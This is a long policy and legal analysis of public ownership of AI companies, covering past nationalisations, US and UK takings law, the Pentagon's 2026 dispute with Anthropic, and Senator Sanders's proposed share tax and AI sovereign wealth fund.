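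Later reviews are more cautious than Megginson and Netter's. Saul Estrin and colleagues (2009) found that companies in former communist countries usually improved when sold to foreign owners, but improved less, and less consistently, when sold to domestic ones. Germà Bel and colleagues (2010) pooled studies of water supply and waste collection and found no systematic savings from private operation. Holger Mühlenkamp (2015) reassessed the wider literature and concluded that it does not show that private companies are generally more efficient than comparable public ones.

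The evidence supports a narrower claim than the 2001 survey made. State ownership is riskiest where the company has no competitors and politicians can use it to please voters or staff. Buying a single AI developer would preserve competition, while a centralised project would end it, at least within the country. Most of this research covers governments selling public companies in established industries, so it offers little direct evidence about taking over private companies whose main product becomes outdated within months.

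### Patterns across the takeovers

Emergency control usually ends within a few years if the companies can survive without it. The American railways and telephone companies kept their owners, accounts and most of their managers, so handing them back was simple. The 2025 intervention at British Steel also began as a temporary measure, but its owner had planned to close the furnaces, so returning the company would have brought back the risk of closure. AI companies that attract private investment are closer to the railways in this respect, so an emergency takeover of one might well be temporary, unless the danger that prompted it remained.

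A takeover is also harder to undo if the government has thoroughly reorganised the industry. The steel companies kept their separate names and managers in 1951, so the Conservatives could sell them one by one. The Coal Board merged the mines into a single organisation, which stayed public for 47 years. A government that took shares in several AI companies could likewise sell those shares later. If it merged the companies' staff, models and data centres into one project, a later government would find it much harder to recreate the original companies.

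Governments and owners often dispute the price, and which side has the advantage depends on the industry's prospects. The telegraph companies could demand payment for profits they had not yet made, while Jingye has to argue that a loss-making steelworks has any value. The leading AI companies resemble the telegraph companies, because investors value them mainly for their expected earnings. A government that bought them early might pay for profits that never came, but waiting for proof of those profits might raise the price.

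Every government in these cases also had several aims. Parliament wanted telegraphs that were cheap and paid for themselves. Ministers now want British Steel to protect jobs, supply the railways, cut its emissions and become profitable. A publicly owned AI company would face similar conflicts if its owner wanted it to be safe, pay dividends and stay ahead of China. Delaying a risky model, for example, could improve safety but reduce dividends and the company's lead over China.

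## What could a government lawfully take from an AI company, and at what price?

The US government has four main ways to own or control an AI company: an act of Congress, the Defense Production Act, emergency powers, and an agreement with the company. Congress can authorise almost any takeover if the government pays. Without a new law, the president can take much less, but can still put heavy pressure on a company that needs government contracts or permissions.

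| Route | What it permits | What it does not permit | Who could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Taking shares, model weights, data centres or a whole company | Taking them without just compensation | The owners, mainly over the price |
| Defense Production Act | Putting government orders first, and perhaps forcing a company to accept contracts | Taking shares or seizing the company | The company that receives the order |
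| Emergency powers | Whatever an existing law allows in that kind of emergency | A general seizure of American companies | The company or its owners |
| Negotiated equity | Accepting shares that a company agrees to hand over, if some law covers the deal | Taking shares from a company that refuses | Possibly a competitor or a shareholder |

### Congress can take almost anything if it pays

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property "for public use, without just compensation". The Supreme Court reads "public use" broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), it let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a redevelopment that the city hoped would bring jobs. Taking over an AI company by law for safety or defence would very probably count as public use too.

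The takings clause also covers intangible property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that a company's trade secrets were property and that the government could owe compensation for disclosing them. Unpublished model weights are trade secrets too, so a law that made a developer hand over a copy might require payment, even though the developer kept the original. The sum might be small if the government used its copy only for its own work, and much larger if it let competitors use it.

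Just compensation usually means fair market value on the day of the taking, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Owners who think the payment is too low can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, but judges rarely stop a taking while the case continues. Congress could therefore take control of a company within days but not learn the final price until years later.

### Why the steel case limits the president

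In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

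Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's seizure of the steel mills. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and added a test that courts still use. Under it, a president has the most power when acting with Congress's authority, an uncertain amount when Congress has been silent, and the least when acting against its wishes. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group.

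President Wilson took over the railways under a 1916 law, but a president who seized an AI company today would probably have no similar law to rely on. The Defense Production Act once let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953 and repealed it in 2009 (Press 2026, *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*). A court applying Jackson's test could take the repeal as a sign that Congress does not want presidents to have this power.

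Declaring a national emergency would not fill the gap. A declaration activates particular powers that Congress has already written into other laws, and none of the obvious ones fits well:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. It could stop a foreign investor from buying shares, but it does not let the government take ownership of an American company.
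- The Communications Act lets the president take over communications networks during a war or the threat of one, for compensation. A data centre full of AI chips is not clearly such a network.
- A section of the 1948 draft law lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain defence orders. It covers goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for military or nuclear programmes, so it suits a purely military model better than one that businesses and households also use.

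Courts may also read such laws narrowly. Early in 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The surviving parts of the Defense Production Act mainly let the government direct and expand production. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of others and, less clearly, make companies accept contracts. Title III lets the government pay to expand production. Title VII includes powers to gather information and review foreign takeovers. The extension in force during the dispute ran to September 2026, so the Act can be used after that only if Congress renews it again.

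Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

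That month the two sides also argued over Claude's part in the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior Pentagon official wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about the operation had raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

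On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the government could use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

The next day, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the threat's legality depended on exactly what the Pentagon wanted. Title I clearly lets the government have its orders filled first for a product that a company already sells. The government's power to demand a product the company does not sell is much less clear, and by default the regulations let companies refuse such orders.

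If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service and that it offered no one an unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thought neither argument was conclusive. But Title I also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary, and Rozenshtein thought this broad wording arguably favoured the government.

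An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would be harder to defend, because the result would look more like a new product. Rozenshtein compared such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, although the FBI was relying on a weaker law. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether a company's training choices count as speech under the First Amendment.

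Rozenshtein added that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which makes his concessions to the Pentagon's side more persuasive.

After Anthropic refused on 26 February, the government used its power as a customer. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* that both men made these announcements on social media and cited no legal authority. The Pentagon made the label official on 3 March. It had never applied one to an American company before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Rozenshtein had already observed that calling Anthropic a risk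 was hard to reconcile with threatening to force it to supply its technology because the country needed it.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A federal court in California temporarily blocked the measures that month, but in April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation (MLex, *Anthropic loses bid for emergency stay of US supply chain designation*). The main rulings conflicted, as these early rulings had.

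| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law under review | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Did it allow the designation? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | No violation, because the Pentagon acted on the refusal of a contract term |
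| Due process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Permanent ban on enforcing the measures | The designation under the 2018 law stands |

The two courts were interpreting different statutes. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and held that this required no bad motive. The definition therefore applied to the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, however good the company's reasons. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the other, narrower law.

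Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that neighbouring words in the 2018 law, such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The courts' disagreement about free speech is more serious, because both were judging the same dispute. The California judge relied heavily on officials' posts, including Hegseth's attack on the company's "corporate virtue-signaling". Techdirt's *Pete Hegseth And His Department Of Unconstitutional Revenge Lose Again In California* (2026) openly sides with Anthropic, but in the long passages it quotes from the ruling, the judge accepts that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. The judge objected to the wider punishment, which included a ban on defence contractors doing any business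 with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Until it does, Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on them.

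The designation transferred no property to the government, so there was nothing to compensate. If the September ruling survives, a president will still be able to make refusal expensive for an AI company that sells to the Pentagon, even if he or she cannot seize the company.

### Shares by agreement

Unlike Truman, who seized the steel mills against their owners' wishes, the Trump administration has acquired its stakes with the companies' formal consent, though some may have felt they had little choice. In *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, Harrell (2025) found that each of the earliest deals relied on a broad reading of a law that did not mention shares.

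The US government took its 9.9% stake in Intel under the CHIPS Act, which funds chip factories in the United States. The Act neither permits nor forbids taking shares in return for a grant, and the Senate never adopted a proposal that would have required the government to do so. The deal gave Intel its money sooner and released it from some of its obligations to build factories. Harrell, a lawyer who had worked in the Biden White House, thought the deal probably complied with the letter of the law but broke its spirit. The government obtained its golden share in US Steel through a foreign takeover review, in which it can negotiate "any agreement or condition" to reduce a security risk.

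The Pentagon has also bought stakes in its own suppliers, including 15% of the mining company MP Materials in mid-2025 and a $1 billion stake in an L3Harris missile business in January 2026. Press, a Harvard law student, concluded that these purchases were probably unlawful. The White House had asked Congress for explicit power to buy shares, and Congress had not granted it. Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president "make provision" for purchases of materials and services but does not mention equity. It also requires him to certify a shortage to Congress and, unless he waives the rule, to get prior authorisation for spending above $50 million. Press found no sign that he had done either. A fund for strengthening defence suppliers might also have provided authority, but the permitted uses that Congress listed for it in December 2025 did not include buying shares.

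Harrell and Press disagree partly because Harrell mostly asks whether any law forbids a stake that the company has accepted, while Press asks whether any law authorises it. Press's question fits Youngstown better, since a president needs a source of legal power even when nobody objects. But a court can rule only if someone sues, and a company that has just taken the government's money is unlikely to do so.

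Press suggests that a competitor might have a legal case. Federal law requires fair competition for contracts, and a rival could argue that the Pentagon cannot judge bids impartially when it owns part of one bidder. If the government took the 5% of OpenAI reportedly under discussion, and the Pentagon then chose OpenAI over another developer, the losing developer might have such a case.

The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 could also limit a larger stake. It requires an agency to have specific authority from Congress to acquire a corporation that will act as an agency. Harrell thought this might limit majority stakes but probably not the government's stake in Intel. The Senate's version of the defence bill for 2027 would explicitly allow one Pentagon office to buy shares, but would limit how much it could invest and in which fields.

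### Is a tax paid in shares really a tax?

Senator Sanders's bill would make the largest AI companies hand over half their stock as a tax. If courts agreed that it was a tax, the owners would receive no compensation. If they ruled that it was a taking, the government would owe the stock's full market value, and the bill would raise little or nothing.

The Supreme Court has long held that ordinary taxes are not takings. In *Brushaber v. Union Pacific Railroad* (1916), it left room for an exception only where a supposed tax is so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation. Supporters could argue that the government may tax a company in cash, and that paying in shares is easier for a young company that needs its cash for chips. The bill also sets general criteria rather than naming companies. It covers those with more than $200 million in AI receipts, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax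 on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

Opponents could rely on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal programme requiring raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government was a taking. Shares, like raisins, are specific property. Supporters might reply that the raisin programme regulated a market and was not a tax, and that an AI company could issue new shares without any investor giving up old ones. But issuing as many new shares as already exist would halve each investor's stake, so a court might see little difference.

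The Constitution creates a separate difficulty because it requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which is hardly practical for a tax on a few companies based mostly in California. Income taxes are exempt from this rule, but Sanders told the Senate that his tax was "not on the profits" of the companies but on their stock. That makes it sound like a tax on property, which the Supreme Court has treated as direct. Supporters would have to defend it as a tax on operating an AI business. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a one-off tax on undistributed foreign profits but declined to decide whether Congress can tax unrealised gains.

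No precedent matches a 50% levy on ownership. A cash tax that companies could choose to pay in shares would look more like an ordinary tax and would probably be more likely to survive a legal challenge. Even under the current bill, companies would normally have to pay first and then sue for a refund, so the government might hold the shares for years before a final ruling.

### The price of half of Anthropic

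Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market. Buying half the company at that price would have cost $875 billion, close to a year of US military spending. At the offer price a day earlier, half would have cost about $750 billion.

The threat of a takeover would also move the price. If V is the company's value without the threat, p is the probability investors assign to a takeover, and L is the fraction of their investment they expect to lose if it happens, then the company's market value is roughly V × (1 − pL). If investors expect full compensation, L is zero and the threat changes little. If they expect the government to take half the company and pay nothing, L is 0.5, and a 20% chance of a takeover lowers the price by 10%.

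| Assumption | Value of the company | Cost of half |
|---|---|---|
| First-day market value | $1.75 trillion | $875 billion |
| 20% chance of losing half without payment | $1.575 trillion | $787.5 billion |
| Purchase at 30% above the market price | $2.275 trillion | $1,137.5 billion |

In the second row, a government that made the threat and then bought at the market price would save $87.5 billion. US courts try to prevent this. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court held that compensation should ignore a fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking itself. Applying that rule to an AI company would be difficult, because its shares might fall for many reasons at once. The threat might also drive researchers and customers away, in which case the government would save money but get a weaker company.

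The third row shows the opposite effect. Buyers of whole companies commonly pay well above the market price to persuade enough shareholders to sell, and a government that bought a company by agreement would probably have to do the same.

The first-day price also reflected political risk. Sanders had published his bill five months earlier, and Anthropic had warned investors in its filing for the share sale of possible "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Nobody can observe V directly, so lawyers for each side would hire experts to estimate it.

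The income might not cover the interest on the debt for a long time. At an assumed rate of 4.5%, borrowing $875 billion costs about $39 billion a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. At that rate, a half share of a full year's cash flow would also be $3.9 billion, about a tenth of the interest. The purchase would pay off only if Anthropic's profits grew enormously, as its other shareholders expect.

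Spending $875 billion would not buy the government control either. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control indefinitely through their special share. Congress could take that share as well, but it has no market price, so a court would have to decide what control of a leading AI company is worth.

### Britain can set its own terms

British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so a takeover authorised by statute could not fail as Truman's did. Parliament can even cancel compensation after the event. In 1964 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that the government owed Burmah Oil compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed during the war. The next year Parliament retrospectively abolished the claim.

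The main limit now comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property but allows governments to take it in the public interest. In *Lithgow v United Kingdom* (1986), former owners of aircraft and shipbuilding companies complained about their compensation. Parliament had nationalised the companies in 1977 but based the compensation on their value in the six months to February 1974, when a Labour government committed to nationalisation came to power. Using the earlier period kept the threat of nationalisation from affecting the price, but it also left out three years of inflation and, for some companies, growth.

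The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. It held that compensation should normally be reasonably related to a property's value, but that major economic reforms may justify paying less than the full market price. It would accept Parliament's judgement unless that judgement was "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

Shareholders in Northern Rock, a bank that the British government nationalised in February 2008, did worse. The bank had been relying on emergency loans from the Bank of England. Parliament told the valuer to assume that this support had ended and that the bank could not continue in business. He concluded that the shares were worth nothing. Shareholders argued that the assumptions made this result inevitable, but they lost in the English courts, and in 2012 the European court rejected their complaint too.

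Parliament could hardly justify valuing a profitable AI company on the assumptions it used for Northern Rock, because the bank depended on public money and the company would not. But under Lithgow it could choose a valuation date before a boom in AI shares and pay much less than an American court would require. The obvious target would be Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Parliament could take the British subsidiary's shares and offices, but not Google's American data centres or any copies of the weights stored in them.

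## Should the public own shares in AI companies?

If the US government bought half of Anthropic at the market price, it would spend hundreds of billions of dollars and the founders would still control the company. Senator Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would use a tax to take half the shares of every large American AI company, including their voting rights, without paying for them. A sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, would hold the shares for the public. OpenAI and President Trump have discussed much smaller stakes. Courts might reject the Sanders tax, but that wouldn't settle whether a lawful version would be a good idea.

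### What the Sanders bill would do

The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* defines AI business broadly, to include large data centres, the chips and other hardware inside them, advanced robotics, and models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. In public, Sanders has focused on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the chipmaker Nvidia would also owe the tax, as would many makers of memory chips, servers and industrial robots.

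Companies would pay in new shares. If a company with 100 million shares issued 50 million more to the government, the government would own a third of the 150 million total. To give the government half, the company would have to issue 100 million. In general, a company with N shares must issue sN/(1 − s) new ones to give the government a fraction s of the company.

| Public stake | New shares for every 100 million existing ones |
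|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 million |
| One third | 50 million |
| 50% | 100 million |
| 60% | 150 million |

The bill uses the 100 million method. It sets the tax so that the Treasury holds 50% of the company's equity immediately after payment. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* reaches the same result. Investors would keep all their shares, but someone who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. A company that underpaid would have to raise the public stake to 60%.

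Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but companies would also owe shares whenever they issued more stock, including stock for employees. Suppose a company worth $200 billion, half owned by the public fund, sells new shares to raise $10 billion for chips. It must give the fund a free share for each one it sells. The company is then worth $210 billion, of which the new investors hold $10 billion. The fund's stake rises from $100 billion to $105 billion, and the earlier private shareholders' stake falls from $100 billion to $95 billion. Those shareholders lose 50 cents for every dollar the company raises, which would be a serious problem for developers that rely on investors to pay for computing.

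Companies that do both AI and other work would have 90 days to separate the two, and the fund would take shares only in the AI business. Google would have to split its AI laboratory from its search engine, and SpaceX would have to split xAI from its rocket business. The bill also forbids any entity with another kind of business from holding an AI company. Read literally, that would force Amazon and Google to sell their stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft its stake in OpenAI.

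A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. No more than four could belong to the same party. The bill directs the commission to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

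A shareholder with exactly half the votes can normally block a resolution but not pass one alone, because a tie fails. Sanders had promised the public equal representation on each company's board, but the bill gives the fund only as many seats as its shares entitle it to elect. But the fund would receive half of every class of stock, so Anthropic would have to issue a second copy of the founders' special share, which would probably end the founders' majority in the general vote.

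Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and it went to committee the same day. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed no further progress by August. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### What OpenAI and the White House have proposed

On 5 June, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the companies. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been privately pitching government ownership to officials since early 2025. Later in June, Trump said that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics, and *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the president was still exploring stakes. Trump gave no percentage and did not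 say whether the shares would carry voting rights.

More details of OpenAI's proposal emerged in July. The Financial Times had learned that Altman was suggesting the government receive a 5% stake in each leading developer, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* described a donation of between 1% and 5% of OpenAI, which would start a public wealth fund without taxpayers' money. A Reuters source cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) said that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism*, by the policy blogger Cameron (2026), still described government shareholdings as an idea in circulation.

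Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors who proposed the share tax, distrust a voluntary deal. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they predict that it would give the public non-voting shares or a slice of revenue, on terms that a later administration could cancel. They also suspect that a company donating shares would expect favours in return, such as weaker regulation. Nobody has published terms that would confirm or refute this. A law that treated every company alike would leave less room for such a trade.

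### How much money would reach the public?

Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion. The bill would authorise Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs. Before those costs, that comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. The table compares this with less favourable assumptions and with OpenAI's proposal.

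| Assumption | Value of public stake | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| Valuations halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |
| Companies pay dividends of 1.2%, and the fund sells nothing | $7 trillion | $84 billion | $250 |
| A 5% stake in the same companies, with a 5% payout | $700 billion | $35 billion | $100 |
| A 5% stake in OpenAI alone, with a 5% payout | $43 billion | $2 billion | $6 |

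The last row uses the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's latest private funding round, as reported in Weiss Ratings' *Government-Owned AI Isn't About Sharing the Wealth*. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would have been worth about $900 billion in total at the time, so most of the $7 trillion would have to come from chipmakers and the AI businesses of the large technology companies.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that if share prices fell, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would not have bought its shares, so it would not lose money it had spent. But it would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in value, and people who relied on the payments would receive less.

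The harder problem is finding cash for the payments, because the fund would hold shares, and a rise in their price produces no cash by itself. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, but conceded that many AI companies were not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 in internal documents, according to a report by The Information that Fortune cited.

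The companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends every year for an owner of half their shares to receive $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, together paid about $630 billion in 2024. Even profitable technology companies usually pay little in dividends, because they prefer to reinvest or buy back shares.

If dividends fell short, the fund could sell shares. The bill provides only that no payout shall "require" a sale, although Roll Call reported that it would ban sales. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect regular sales. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, and it would lose its guaranteed veto with the first sale. It could also use its votes to press for higher dividends, which would leave the companies less money for research, safety work or new data centres. Otherwise Congress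 would have to borrow, raise other taxes or pay people less. The fund could therefore pay $1,000 a person, but at today's profits it could not do so for long without giving up some of its control.

### Does collective knowledge give the public a claim?

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the public is owed half the stock because the companies made their models using people's books, songs, journalism, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He concludes that the resulting wealth must benefit everyone. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that the models would be worthless without the public's data.

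AI models would also be worthless without chips, electricity and engineers. The fact that an ingredient is necessary does not establish what share its suppliers should receive, and the argument gives no reason to choose 50% over 5%. Drug companies and novelists also build on knowledge that other people created, yet few people think the public should own half of their work.

AI companies copied particular works in bulk, and the owners of those works can seek payment themselves. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Payments of this kind reward the people who contributed, whereas equal payments from the Sanders fund would give a novelist the same amount as someone who had never published anything.

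Individual fees work badly for the millions of people whose forum posts and product reviews were used to train AI, since each person's contribution is worth almost nothing. A payment to everyone may be the only practical way to compensate them. Either public shares or a cash tax could fund it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. The federal government already taxes company profits at 21%, which resembles holding a non-voting stake. Shares would let the public benefit from a rise in a company's value before it had profits to tax. But being owed money for past work doesn't obviously entitle anyone to vote on what the company does next.

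The argument would also support claims from people in other countries. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and many of them wrote text that AI companies used. If that contribution entitles Americans to half the shares, people in India or Brazil could claim the other half, which would leave private investors with nothing. Sanders could answer that Congress can tax only companies within its reach and that other governments can do the same. But then the reason for paying only Americans would be Congress's power to tax, not their contribution to "the collective knowledge of humanity."

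The argument that the public is owed shares because AI was trained on its work also fits chipmakers poorly. Nvidia's engineers used published science, as all engineers do, but they didn't make chips out of other people's writing. Yet hardware companies would supply much of the fund's value.

A better argument for shares is based on jobs. If AI replaces workers, their wages may fall while AI companies' profits rise. Public shareholdings would then pay most when people needed the money most, much like insurance. Bearer-Friend and Polcz come close to this argument when they write that investors are betting on a huge transfer of wealth from labour to capital. Unlike the collective-knowledge argument, the jobs argument gives a reason to prefer shares to a fixed fee. But it does not show that the fund should own only AI companies, because much of the gain might go to banks, retailers and other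 businesses that use AI to cut their payrolls. A fund that owned a small share of the whole stock market would share in those gains too.

### Would a government that profits from AI still restrain it?

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security researcher Bruce Schneier support Senator Bernie Sanders's aims but think public shareholdings could defeat them. They argue in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that the government would gain whenever AI shares rose, so it would be tempted to relax rules, protect the companies from competitors and encourage people to use AI even where it did harm. Senator Angus King of Maine similarly objected to a "built-in conflict of interest", as quoted in *Government stakes in AI* (Chalfant, 2026).

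A larger public stake would increase the temptation to avoid safety laws that lower AI companies' valuations. On Senator Sanders's estimate, a safety law that cut AI valuations by 10% would reduce the yearly payout by $35 billion, or about $100 a person. If the government held only 5% of OpenAI, the same fall would cost each American about 60 cents a year.

Both sides cite the sovereign wealth funds of Norway and Alaska, but neither fund is much like the proposed one.

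| | Norway | Alaska | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the assets | The state's income from oil and gas | Part of the state's oil royalties | New shares in AI companies |
| What the fund holds | Small stakes in more than 7,000 companies, all abroad, plus bonds and property | A varied portfolio | Half of each large AI company |
| Who receives the payout | The national budget | Residents and the state budget | Residents and public services, as Congress decides |

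Norway and Alaska invested income from one risky industry in many others. The Sanders fund would instead concentrate its investments in AI, at least until it sold some of its shares, so a collapse in AI stocks would reduce the value of all its holdings at once.

Norway's fund is worth more than $2 trillion. Nathan Sanders and Schneier argue that its oil shares have not made oil companies greener, and that Norway's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy. Norway does depend on oil companies, but the fund's shares are probably not the main cause. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and owns about two-thirds of Equinor, the largest producer in Norwegian waters. The tax and the Equinor stake give it a far larger financial interest in drilling than the fund's small holdings in foreign oil companies do. In 2017 the fund's managers recommended selling its oil and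 gas shares because the country was already so exposed to the oil price, but the government later agreed to sell only some of them.

This weakens the alternative that Nathan Sanders and Schneier prefer, which is to tax AI companies and build a public AI service to compete with them. They mention Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use, but a government that relied on that tax would also collect more money as companies built more data centres. Norway's example suggests that any large income from one industry can create the conflict, even without shares. An energy tax would at least reward companies for using less power, while a shareholder gains from almost anything that raises profits.

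Alaska's fund, worth over $89 billion, shows how unreliable a yearly dividend can be. Each resident received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Legislators set the amount, and the same money could go to schools and other services. Alaskan politicians of both parties have generally supported drilling, which is consistent with the conflict-of-interest argument, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the dividend because Alaska would depend on oil for jobs and taxes even without one.

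Supporters of public shareholdings can reply that the income and the votes can go to different people. The Treasury could collect dividends on non-voting shares while a regulator that did not stand to gain from a higher share price decided which models were safe to release. Norway separates some of these roles in its sovereign wealth fund, where the finance ministry sets the rules and the central bank manages the investments.

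The Sanders bill would have one commission vote the shares and manage the fund, but does not require it to maximise returns. It also protects the commission's representatives on company boards from lawsuits if they put public goals ahead of profit. This partly answers another complaint from Nathan Sanders and Schneier, who argue that American public pension funds must put returns first and so do little to change corporate behaviour. Congress would still have a conflict of interest, because it would spend the payout and also write the safety laws that might reduce it.

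### What could the public do with its votes?

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, consider the money a fairly small part of the case for public shareholdings. They expect dividends only in the tens of billions of dollars, accept that AI may be a bubble, and care more about votes and board seats. Americans cannot elect OpenAI's directors or vote on whether a chatbot should favour accuracy over keeping people engaged, but directors chosen by a public fund could raise such questions inside the company.

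Wilkins and Tucker also argue that shareholders can act faster than regulators. Within months of gaining partial control of US Steel, the Trump administration made the company reopen a plant in Granite City, Illinois. They point out that Norway's fund uses its votes to limit executives' pay and promote the hiring of women. Norway's stakes are small, so it usually has to persuade other shareholders, whereas the Sanders fund could block a resolution alone.

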